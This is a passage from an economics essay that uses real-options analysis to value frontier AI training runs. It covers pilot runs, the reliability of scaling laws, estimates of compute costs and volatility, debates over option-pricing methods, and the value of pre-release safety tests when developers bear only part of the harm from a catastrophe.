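The rule for weighting the branches comes from Smith and Nau. The analyst assigns risk-neutral probabilities to the market branches, uses the developer's own honest forecast for the private branches, and discounts everything at the risk-free rate. *Valuing Oil Properties* (Smith and McCardle, 1998) applied the rule to an oil field, where a firm can hedge the oil price by trading futures but can't hedge the flow from a particular well.

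The table combines the pilot with the demand tree. Demand multiplies the model's value by 1.5 or 2/3, as before, and the delay loss is 10 percent.

| Demand | Method | Weight | Model's value | Best choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Scales | 0.424 × 0.5 | 24.3 | Start | 15.3 |
| Up | Fails | 0.424 × 0.5 | 2.7 | Drop | 0 |
| Down | Scales | 0.576 × 0.5 | 10.8 | Start | 1.8 |
| Down | Fails | 0.576 × 0.5 | 1.2 | Drop | 0 |

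Smith and McCardle first average over the private outcomes within each state of the market, which gives 7.65 if demand is up and 0.9 if it is down. They then average over the market states, 0.424 × 7.65 + 0.576 × 0.9 = 3.76, and discount to get 3.69. After subtracting the cost of the pilot, the plan is worth 3.19. This is slightly more than the 3.03 in the simpler example because, under the risk-neutral weights, the model's value grows at the safe rate before the delay loss, while the simpler example held it flat.

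Waiting without a pilot reveals demand but not whether the method scales, and is worth 1.87, as in the deferral tree. Learning about demand hardly helps a developer that must decide at six months, because it will start if the method scales, whether demand has risen or fallen. If it has another six months to decide, it should hold off when the method scales but demand has fallen, because waiting is worth 2.32 and starting 1.8. This option to wait raises the value of the whole plan to 3.33.

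The risk-neutral weight of 0.424 applies only to market risk. It is lower than a forecast of even odds because investors want compensation for bearing that risk. They need none for the risk that one method fails, which they can spread across many companies, so the method's success keeps its forecast probability. Using 0.424 there too would wrongly reduce the 3.19 to 2.63. The developer itself may still mind the risk of failure, and Smith and McCardle allow for this by replacing each average over private risks with the certain sum that a cautious firm would accept instead. For a firm that would only just take an even bet to win 10 or lose 5, the pilot plan is worth about 2.05 and committing now is worth about −1.9, so caution strengthens the case for a pilot.

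The odds of success can differ between the up and down branches if the two risks are related. But the method requires share prices to be independent of the firm's private knowledge. This assumption could be false for a leading AI developer, because it may learn something from a successful pilot that will later move share prices across the sector.

The other difficulty is that the tree grows quickly. With four branches at each step, two steps make 16 paths and ten steps make more than a million, although many of them can merge. Smith recommends random simulation when a project has several sources of uncertainty. For a training run, a short tree whose steps match the real decision points is probably more useful.

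### How well small runs predict large ones

The pilot in these examples is always right. Suppose instead that it gives the correct answer with probability *a*, whether that answer is yes or no. After an encouraging result, the model's average value is then 0.9 × [18a + 2(1 − a)], and the plan is worth

0.5 × (14.4a − 7.2) / 1.02 − 0.5.

A pilot that is right 80 percent of the time makes the plan worth 1.62. If the pilot's accuracy is below about 71 percent, the developer would do better to commit without one.

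Small runs have the best record at comparing options. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 runs to test whether small models rank training data recipes in the same order as large models do. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with ordinary settings. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model, raised it above 0.92. If the results are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to picking the better of two recipes about 78 and 88 percent of the time. Pilots with that accuracy would be worth about 1.5 and 2.2 in the example, though choosing between two recipes is easier than judging whether either is worth 9.

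How much developers learn from a pilot also depends on how they score the small models. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that at small scales, the probability a model gives to the correct answer predicts which training data is best at least as well as the share of questions it gets right. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that on two common tests, small models that did no better than guessing still responded to changes in data much as large ones did. A pilot can therefore be informative even when the small model performs poorly.

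Forecasting how good the large model will be is harder. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are curves describing how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as it gets more parameters, data and computing. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They could not detect the law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 combinations it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, so a badly tuned pilot may lead a developer to reject a method that would have worked. They warn that even with thorough tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and frontier models are thousands of times larger than any they tested.

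Thorough pilots also cost more. According to the same paper, experiments, not final training runs, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. The pilot cost of 0.5 may therefore be too low for a run costing 9.

Customers pay for what a model can do, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that it can do more. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Scores on one test of common sense improved steadily in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also points to benchmarks on which models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute.

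*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple curve in training compute, as long as the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed. These findings are compatible if prediction works well when little else changes between the small run and the large one. Prediction would then work well for a developer scaling up a familiar recipe, but the developer in the example is piloting a new method and has no earlier large runs of it to check the curve against.

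Checkpoints from the large run itself should be better evidence, since they need much less extrapolation. They can still mislead, because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and a mid-run checkpoint comes before that. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues cut their prediction error by 98 percent when they included this final phase. A developer deciding whether to pay the last 6 could copy the checkpoint, finish training the copy quickly at a falling learning rate, and judge the result.

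A developer has less need for a pilot when the run itself gives better evidence. Suppose the developer could run the pilot that is right 80 percent of the time, but would learn the answer anyway after the first payment of 3. Ignoring interest, running the pilot and then paying in two steps is worth 2.08, while skipping the pilot is worth 3. The pilot would have to be right 98 percent of the time to justify the delay. These figures assume that stopping saves the whole last payment. If it saves less than about 62 percent of that payment, the 80 percent pilot becomes worthwhile, provided the developer runs it before signing the contracts.

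## Choosing the inputs when no market prices the risk

The numbers in the examples so far were given, but a real developer has to find them. It can take the interest rate from government bond yields and some of the costs from contracts. It has to rely mostly on judgment to estimate what an unfinished model will earn and how much that figure could change in a year.

### What one run costs

The running example's $9 billion is far above the published estimates for a single run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run to date, using data from the research organization Epoch AI. In July 2026 the highest cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars (at 2023 prices), roughly ten times the figure for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

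Epoch AI estimates which chips a developer used and for how long, then counts their depreciation and electricity as the cost of the run. It relies on outside reporting when the developer discloses nothing, so the errors could be large. The method also leaves out staff pay. When Epoch AI worked out the full cost of developing a model, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of it.

Forecasts were higher than these estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and cited Amodei's prediction that runs would cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years of that.

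The final run is a small part of what a model costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. By that ratio, a final run costing 0.9 belongs to a program costing 9, so the 9 in the example makes more sense today as the cost of the whole program behind a model. That affects the decision, because a program consists largely of experiments that the developer can stop one at a time.

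A single run costing 9 may not be far off, though. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, 9 is a little under three months' spending.

Even the historical figures need checking. Kahn puts Anthropic's first-half computing costs at $12.1 billion, with $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure. Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, so the higher total would mean that spending fell from $6.5 billion in the first quarter, which is hard to believe of a company growing this fast. The lower total is probably the better measure of computing costs.

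### The data centers are a separate commitment

The sums in Anthropic's contracts are much larger. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Forlini reports another $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centers that Anthropic is setting up with other partners. EconoTimes reports that about half of the company's $900.9 billion in obligations will arise before the end of 2030.

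None of this belongs in the commitment cost of one run, since Anthropic owes it whether or not that run goes ahead. An analyst who divides the total among the planned runs will make every run look too expensive to start, even though canceling one would save almost none of it.

A run's chip time should be valued at what the chips would otherwise earn, which can be well above or below the contract price. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, according to EconoTimes. If so, capacity should be scarce in most other scenarios, and an hour of chip time should be worth more than Anthropic pays for it. Kahn's figures are consistent with this, with $2.4 billion of serving costs bringing in $16.28 billion of revenue, or almost seven dollars for each dollar spent. The next customer is surely worth less than the average one, but a run that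 displaces paying customers could still cost several times its chip bill. In a slump, the same run could cost almost nothing.

### Project value and volatility

Project value is the hardest input to estimate. It should count only what the new model adds. If a developer would earn 6 by continuing to sell its old model and 16 by replacing it, the project value is 10.

Company accounts show total sales, not this difference. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, but they are not guaranteed to continue at that level. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion in customer contracts still to fulfill, less than that quarter's sales. Any sales beyond those contracts are a forecast of what customers will buy, at prices that rivals may force down.

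Analysts now have some market evidence for volatility. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and US exchanges launched options on them four days later (Bulusu, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*, 2026). An analyst can work backward from an option's price to the volatility that traders expect, which is a more useful estimate than one based on a few days of price history.

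Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that by November 24 Anthropic's stock was 34 percent below its peak of $115. The example's yearly volatility of 57 percent corresponds to typical daily moves of about 3.6 percent, so a 13 percent fall is more than three times the usual size. But shares often swing in their first days of trading, so this volatility may not last.

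Share volatility also needs adjusting before it goes into the tree. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whatever its customers do, so bad news lowers the value of its shares by a larger percentage than the value of the business as a whole. If the fixed payments were worth 44 percent of the business, a share volatility of 57 percent would imply 32 percent for the business. But one model is riskier than a company that sells several, which calls for a correction upward. Nobody knows how far these two corrections cancel out.

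The alternative is to ask the developer's staff for a range. Suppose they are 80 percent sure that a model worth about 10 today will be worth between 4.8 and 20.8 in a year. If proportional changes follow a normal distribution, that range implies a volatility of 57 percent. A range of 6.7 to 15 implies 32 percent. Both ranges sound reasonable, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

### Delay, interest and recovery

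The delay loss depends on how quickly a new model loses its edge. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. If a model's whole value came from its lead, and rivals kept to their own schedules, a six-month delay would reduce that value by 29 to 50 percent. Both figures exceed the 24 percent at which the developer in the example should stop waiting.

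That is an upper range, because PitchBook also argues that switching costs keep customers in place after the lead has gone. If the lead accounts for less than about half of the model's value, the delay loss stays below 24 percent even with a six-month half-life. The lead's share of the value is a guess, but a developer could improve it by checking how quickly its customers left after rivals' earlier releases.

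Delay can also save money because hardware and software keep improving, so a developer that starts later gets more for the same budget. Epoch AI has modeled how long a training run should last given this improvement. With a 10 percent delay loss, the right to wait is worth 2.43 instead of 1.87 if the cost of training an equally good model falls by 10 percent every half-year.

The interest rate is the easiest input to find, as long as the developer uses the risk-free rate and not the rate on its own loans, which includes a charge for default risk. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $35 billion of that pays for chips, and the chip designer Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying. Part of the loss from stopping would therefore fall on Broadcom, so Anthropic would save more by stopping than society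 would.

What else a developer can recover depends on the contract. Anthropic can leave its original SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice, according to the filing Willison quotes, but it can't cancel the minimum payments that Sean describes. Against those payments, it can recover only what the chips earn elsewhere, which falls with demand for AI. In the deferral example, the right to stop would justify starting now only if the developer could still recover more than 8.2 of the 9 after demand had fallen for half a year. That much seems impossible to recover from a run already six months old.

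### How much the inputs matter

The table changes one input at a time in the deferral example with a 10 percent delay loss.

| Change | Start now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.87 |
| Model worth 8 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Model worth 12 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Run costs 8 | 2 | 2.31 |
| Run costs 10 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Volatility of 32% | 1 | 1.08 |
| Volatility of 98% | 1 | 3.06 |
| Delay loss of 5% per half-year | 1 | 2.19 |
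| Delay loss of 20% per half-year | 1 | 1.25 |
| No interest | 1 | 1.80 |
| Interest of 4% per half-year | 1 | 1.94 |

The interest rate, which the developer knows best, hardly matters. Project value and volatility, which it knows least, matter most.

With a volatility of 32 percent, waiting is still better, but the break-even delay loss falls from 24 percent per half-year to about 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent in the example. By Damodaran's rule of thumb, the developer should then start at once if the model has less than about four and a half years of earnings ahead of it, instead of about two, and few people would expect any of today's models to last that long.

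Copeland and Keenan point out that flexibility is worth most when a project would roughly break even without it. A developer that is sure its model will earn twice what it costs can skip most of this work. The example was close to break-even from the start, where the method is most useful but also most fragile.

### When nothing traded moves with the project

Better estimates would not remove a deeper problem. The tree's weight of 0.424 assumes that an investor can trade a share that moves with the project, but nobody can buy a share in a half-trained model. Copeland and Keenan give this as one of three reasons why companies had made little use of option pricing by 1998, since the original techniques required the uncertainty to come from a traded commodity such as oil or gold. (The others were that the idea was new and the mathematics hard.)

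One approach is to use a traded asset as a stand-in for the unpriced risk. This has become easier for a frontier developer because Anthropic's shares now react daily to news about demand for AI. But they also react to investors' mood and to news about the company's lawsuits, suppliers and other models. Inquisitr noted that the cause of the shares' fall on November 24 was not immediately clear.

A stand-in's usefulness depends on its correlation with the project. With a correlation of 0.9, an investor who used the share to offset the project's risk would still face 44 percent of the original spread of outcomes, and with a correlation of 0.5, 87 percent. A share in the whole company may track demand fairly well, but it can hardly track whether one training method will scale, since outsiders may not know that the developer is trying it.

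Tom Copeland and Vladimir Antikarov proposed a way to avoid the search in their book *Real Options* (2001). They treat the project's present value, calculated without flexibility, as the best unbiased estimate of what the project would sell for if it were traded, so the project serves as its own stand-in. They called this assumption the marketed asset disclaimer, and the 10 in the running example also rests on it.

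They had a fair defense. A firm that calculates a net present value of 1 for a project costing 9 has already valued the project at 10, using a discount rate taken from traded investments of similar risk. If the firm trusts that value enough to invest, it has little reason to reject it as the starting point for a tree.

In *Real Options Analysis: Where Are the Emperor's Clothes?* (2005), Adam Borison compared five ways of valuing real options and argued that they rest on conflicting assumptions, so a firm's answer may depend on which textbook it used. He also objected that the present value in Copeland and Antikarov's method is the analyst's opinion. Traders can profit by correcting a mispriced share, but no trade can correct an analyst's estimate of 12 for something the market would value at 8. In the table, that error makes starting now and waiting look almost equally good for a run the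 developer should not start now.

He also questioned how Copeland and Antikarov model changes in value. They relied on a proof by the economist Paul Samuelson that properly anticipated prices fluctuate randomly. The proof concerns market prices, but an internal estimate can drift, jump or stay the same for months because nobody has updated it.

A more important difficulty for training runs is that Copeland and Antikarov's procedure simulates all of a project's uncertainties together and reduces them to one volatility. Consider​ing the run whose model will be worth 18 if the method scales and 2 if it fails, suppose demand multiplies either value by 1.5 or 2/3 over half a year. The two risks together give a volatility of about 166 percent. With that volatility, the deferral tree gives waiting a value of 4.78, compared with 1.87 when the tree includes only demand. The higher figure overstates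 the value of waiting by nearly 3, because waiting reveals nothing about whether the method scales.

Copeland and Antikarov answered Borison in *Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge* (2005). They listed tests for a practical method and argued that theirs passes. Among other things, managers should be able to follow the mathematics, and the method should use as much market information as possible. Their answer is reasonable for a factory whose main risk is the price of its product, but for a training run that depends on an untried technique, pooling the risks hides the distinction that determines whether the developer should wait or run a pilot.

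Borison preferred the approach of Smith and Nau's *Valuing Risky Projects* (1995), which treats market risk and private risk separately and gave the pilot plan its value of 3.19. Smith and Nau also showed that when part of the risk is private, market prices alone can leave a wide range of possible values. In the pilot example, the right to start the run after the pilot could be priced anywhere from 0, if the method is certain to fail, to 7.38, if it is certain to work, without giving a trader a sure profit. The developer's forecast of even odds gives a value of 3.69, or 3.19 after subtracting the 0.5 that the pilot costs.

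So the valuation depends heavily on a number that someone in the company has to supply, and the people who know most about a training method are often those who want to try it. However, an error in that number can change the valuation without changing the decision.

| Chance that the method scales | Commit now | Run the pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.2 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.19 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.66 |

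Colleagues who disagree this widely about the method would value the run very differently, but all of them should vote for the pilot. Only someone at least 75 percent confident should want to skip it.

Market risk and private risk can overlap, but Smith and Nau's approach suits training runs best because it requires developers to state which risks the market has priced and which they have estimated themselves.

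### Whether firms use it

Most companies don't value real options formally. John Graham and Campbell Harvey surveyed 392 chief financial officers for *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Finance* (2001). About 27 percent said they always or almost always included real options when assessing a project, and about three quarters said the same of net present value. In *Are "Real Options" Actually Used in the Real World?* (2007), Stanley Block found that 40 of 279 large American companies, or 14 percent, used real options. Non-users most often cited a lack of support from top management.

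Copeland and Keenan describe a maker of jet engines that let airlines cancel aircraft leases for a small penalty. Its finance staff valued this right at 83 percent of the engine's price on narrow-body aircraft. The company stopped offering it to the airlines with the most variable demand, which saved tens of millions of dollars when air travel slumped about a year later. A supplier that lets an AI developer cancel computing on 90 days' notice is giving away a similar right.

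Firms may also act as the theory recommends without doing the calculation. Alberto Moel and Peter Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 in *When Are Real Options Exercised?* (2002). Closures depended on the gold price, its volatility, operating costs and the cost of closing, much as a real options model predicts. They also depended on how the company's other mines were doing, which a model of one mine leaves out. A developer training several AI models may likewise continue or stop one run for reasons that have little to do with that run.

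Ryan Kellogg tested the response to volatility more directly in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014). He compared oil drilling in Texas between 1993 and 2003 with the volatility implied by options on oil futures. When traders expected larger price swings, companies reduced drilling by about the amount that is optimal in theory. But these companies could look up the price of oil and its implied volatility every day. His result is weaker evidence about firms that have to estimate both themselves, as AI developers do.

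## Adding uncertainty about safety

In every example so far, a developer could lose at most the money it spent. A model that caused a catastrophe could lead to far greater losses, mostly for people who had no say in the decision. The calculation must therefore include the harm L, the total loss to everyone affected if an unsafe model causes a catastrophe, and a way to use the results of safety tests.

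### Money spent and harm done

A developer can't recover the money it has spent on a run, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. Environmental economists have long studied decisions that involve both kinds of irreversibility. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) considers a policy to cut emissions. Such a policy forces companies to buy equipment they can't resell, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution builds up and may take a very long time to clear, which is a reason to act now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes the same conflict in climate policy.

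In Pindyck's example, the policy costs $2 billion, and a conventional calculation favors adopting it immediately. If 2 percent of the pollution disappears each year, society gains $87 million by waiting ten years to learn how costly the damage is, but if only 1 percent disappears, society loses $162 million by waiting.

For a developer deciding whether to start a run, both kinds of irreversibility favor waiting, because starting spends the money and creates the risk. The conflict returns when a government considers stopping developers, because a pause postpones whatever good their models would do, and part of that loss is permanent too. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might make it possible to prevent many such deaths.

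### Quasi-option value

Three years before Myers's paper on real options, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how society should treat a development that would permanently destroy a natural area of uncertain value. They concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such activities. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the value they identified quasi-option value, which is what the chance to learn is worth to someone who has put off an irreversible step.

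The OECD chapter gives the example of a forest that its owner could turn into farmland. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it proves less valuable, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Waiting lets the owner choose the better use in each case, whereas clearing the forest today can't be undone if it would have been worth 320.

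Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how quasi-option value differs from real option value as Dixit and Pindyck defined it. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting when the decision maker will learn something, minus the value of waiting when it will learn nothing. Real option value compares the best plan that allows waiting with the best choice between acting now and never acting.

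The two can be equal, as in the opening example, where the run costs 9 and yields a model worth 15 or 5, but they differ once delay has a cost.

| Loss from delay | Start now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the last row, the chance to learn is worth 0.75 to a developer that has to wait, but a developer free to choose should start now. So a positive real option value is enough to justify waiting, but a positive quasi-option value is not. Under Traeger's rule for quasi-option value, the developer should start only if the run's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what the right to start later would be worth without learning. With free delay, the net present value is 1 and the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so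 the developer should wait.

Economists have confused the two option values. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, corrected an earlier claim by Fisher that they were the same. The OECD chapter adds to the confusion by using "quasi-option value" to mean the gain from waiting compared with the best immediate choice, which is much closer to what Traeger calls the Dixit-Pindyck value. Anyone who quotes an option value for a pause should say which alternative the pause is being compared with.

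Quasi-option value is useful for safety questions because it isolates the value of what people learn during a delay. If nobody does safety research during a pause and no other evidence arrives, the quasi-option value is zero, however dangerous the model may be, though the pause might still be worthwhile because it postpones the danger. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of the information in the decision as a whole. For a yes-or-no choice, the value of the information is never larger than the quasi-option value. For example, with a 30 percent loss from delay, the information is worth nothing overall, because the developer should start now whether or not it would learn anything by waiting.

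Quasi-option value may also matter less than more ordinary estimates. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but affected the decision considerably less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For AI, the size of L could easily matter more than quasi-option value too.

### Why volatility misleads

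More volatility makes an ordinary option more valuable because its holder keeps the gains and can avoid the losses. This can produce absurd results when the uncertainty is about safety, because greater doubt can make the project look more attractive. Suppose a developer becomes less sure that its planned model will be safe, and its analyst responds by raising the volatility in the deferral tree from 57 to 98 percent. With a 10 percent delay loss, the value of the right to wait then rises from 1.87 to 3.06.

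Raising the tree's volatility misrepresents uncertainty about safety because it makes up moves larger as well as down moves. At 98 percent volatility, an up move doubles the AI model's value instead of raising it by half, but a model doesn't become more useful because it might be dangerous. Value in the tree also can't fall below zero, while the harm from a catastrophe can exceed anything the model would have earned.

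Correcting the average doesn't solve the problem, as Pindyck's emissions example shows. He first assumes that a ton of pollution will cost society either $10 or $30 a year. He then widens the range to $0 or $40, which leaves the average at $20. The gain from waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million, so a worse worst case strengthens the argument for delaying protection. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle." Society benefits from waiting only if the damage turns out to be small, because it then avoids spending $2 billion on a policy that would do little good. If the damage turns out to be large, society adopts the policy then.

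His result depends on the policy still being useful ten years later. If the damage could come all at once, we might first learn of the danger from the catastrophe itself, when there would be nothing left for the policy to protect.

The same limit applies to a developer's right to shelve a model. Declining to release it prevents only the harm that release would cause. A model could do damage during training if engineers give it access to real computer systems, and thieves could copy the weights and use them without caring how the model did on its safety tests. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe one has a 5 percent chance of causing the full harm before anyone decides about its release. The expected loss is then

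0.1 × 0.05 × L = 0.005L,

which is 0.5 if L is 100 and 5 if L is 1,000. An analyst should subtract this from the value of the run before considering release at all.

### A safety test before release

Now suppose the developer has finished the run. It can't get the 9 back, so only the consequences of release matter. A safe model would gain 10. An unsafe one would gain nothing and cause harm L, and the developer thinks that 10 percent of models like this one are unsafe. For the moment, the developer counts all of the harm, whoever suffers it. Release without any test is worth

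0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L,

so it pays only if L is below 90.

The developer also has a test, which fails 80 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. To see what a result means, imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. (All these rates are illustrative.)

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Fail | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |

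A pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to 2.4 percent, and a fail raises it to 47 percent. The test catches four out of five unsafe models, but a model that fails is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, because safe models are so much more common that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

Releasing the models that pass would gain 810 × 10 and lose 20 × L, so it is worthwhile if L is below 405. Releasing the ones that fail would gain 90 × 10 and lose 80 × L, so it is worthwhile only if L is below 11.25.

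If L is 100, a developer without a test should shelve the model and get nothing. With the test, it can release the model after a pass and shelve it after a fail, which is worth

0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1.

The test is therefore worth 6.1, while a perfect test would be worth 9. If the test caught only 40 percent of unsafe models, 6 percent of all models would be unsafe and still pass, so it would be worth only 8.1 − 6 = 2.1.

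| Harm L | Best value without the test | Best value with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 300 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test takes no time in this example, so the last column is also its quasi-option value. This value peaks at 6.3 when L is 90, where the developer would be indifferent between releasing the model and shelving it without the test's result. The test is worth nothing when L is 10, because the developer would release the model even if it failed, or when L is 1,000, because the developer would shelve the model even if it passed.

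An L of 1,000 is $1 trillion, and a catastrophe could be worse. If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed a million people would have an L of 10,000. Passing this test would then justify release only if the developer had good reason to think, before testing, that the chance of the model being unsafe was below about 0.45 percent.

With L at 1,000 and the same rate of false alarms, passing a better test would justify release if that test caught at least 92 percent of unsafe models. With L at 10,000, it would have to catch more than 99 percent.

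Developers can also make a test stricter, though this produces more false alarms. Suppose a stricter version fails 95 percent of unsafe models and 30 percent of safe ones. If L is 100, the stricter version is worth 5.8, slightly less than the original's 6.1. If L is 1,000, it is worth 1.3, while the original is worth nothing. The stricter version is better once L exceeds 120.

Another approach is to require a model to pass two tests. If each is as good as the original and they make their mistakes independently, only 4 percent of unsafe models will pass both. The pair is worth 6.89 when L is 100 and 3.29 when L is 1,000. But if the second test takes half a year and the delay reduces the gain from a safe model by 10 percent, waiting for the second result is worth 6.16 when L is 100, barely more than the 6.1 from releasing the model after the first. When L is 1,000, waiting is worth 2.56 and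 is clearly the right choice.

Repeating a test until the model passes has the opposite effect. If a developer releases a model that passes either of two independent tests, the value at an L of 100 falls to 5.31, because 36 percent of unsafe models pass at least one.

These calculations assume that the developer has already paid for the run, so releasing the model could be right even if starting the run was a mistake. Before the run starts, the prospect of a tested model is worth only 6.1 with an L of 100, which is less than the run's cost of 9. The developer shouldn't start the run unless a safe model would gain at least 13.6, and any harm that could happen before release raises that minimum.

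### When the developer bears little of the harm

No developer would pay for all the harm in a large catastrophe. Suppose the most it could lose, through damages, lost customers and a lower share price, is 10, whatever the value of L. After a fail, release has an average value to the developer of 0.09 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.1 for each model tested. This is only just positive, but the developer would still release the model whatever the result. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to run it.

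If L is 100, society loses 1 on average when the developer releases every model, but would gain 6.1 if the developer released only models that passed the test. If L is 1,000, releasing every model loses society 91 on average. The developer would have a financial reason to shelve a model that failed only if the developer had to bear more than 11.25 of the harm, and to shelve one that passed only if it had to bear more than 405. Making developers liable for more of the harm would help, but courts can't collect more than a developer has.

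Developers don't capture all the benefits either. If a safe model gives its users another 10 on top of what the developer earns, society's limits on L double, to 180 without a test, 810 after a pass and 22.5 after a fail. A developer that bore all the harm would then be too cautious. But when L is in the hundreds or thousands, the uncounted harm is likely to be much larger than the uncounted benefit.

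Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that companies adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that releases an AI system if users will pay more than the harm the developer itself expects to suffer. Society would want the system released only if its value to users exceeded the expected harm to everyone. The developer and society make the same choice when the expected harm is low or very high. In between, the developer releases systems that society would not want released. A developer that suffers none of the harm will release anything people are willing to buy.

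They add a difference in beliefs, because developers may sincerely think their systems are safer than other people do. This matters even for a developer that bears all the harm. Suppose it believes that 2 percent of its models are unsafe, while everybody else believes that 10 percent are. After a failed test, the developer would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 14 percent instead of 47 percent, and would release it if L was below about 61. Everybody else would want it shelved if L was above 11.25. Between those two values, they would disagree about the release even if they agreed about the test, its result and the harm.

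### Learning from a limited release

Some risks may show up only when people use a model. Guerreiro and colleagues account for this by letting the developer release a system to a limited group first. A larger group is more likely to reveal a problem but also exposes more people to it. Since the developer counts only part of the harm, it runs a larger trial than society would choose. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer limiting access to learn about the risks.

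How far this can replace testing before release depends on whether society can reverse the damage. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology that brings a benefit b in each of two periods but, with probability μ, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. Society finds out about the damage only by using the technology. If it can then stop, full adoption in the first period is worth

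b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves harmless.

With b = 10, d = 50 and δ = 0.9, if society learned nothing from using the technology, it should adopt it only if the chance of damage were below 20 percent. If it learns and can stop, the limit rises to 32 percent, because finding out whether the technology causes damage can justify risking one bad period. (The general formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error, so the 32 percent comes from the expression above.) If society can't stop after adopting the technology, full adoption at the start makes sense only if the chance of damage is below 12 percent.

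Gans contrasts this with the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's work that society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. This "lab learning," as he calls it, favors delay, especially when adoption is hard to reverse. Neither assumption fits every risk from a frontier model. A limited release can reveal how often people use a model for fraud, and the developer can then change the model or withdraw it. But if the danger is that somebody will use the model to make a biological weapon, a release could reveal it only after the harm had occurred. A small trial that goes well is weak evidence about such a danger, since only a tiny fraction of users would try to make one.

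Guerreiro and colleagues find that experimenting on users has no value when a release can't be reversed. Society should then allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone.

### Bostrom's testing model

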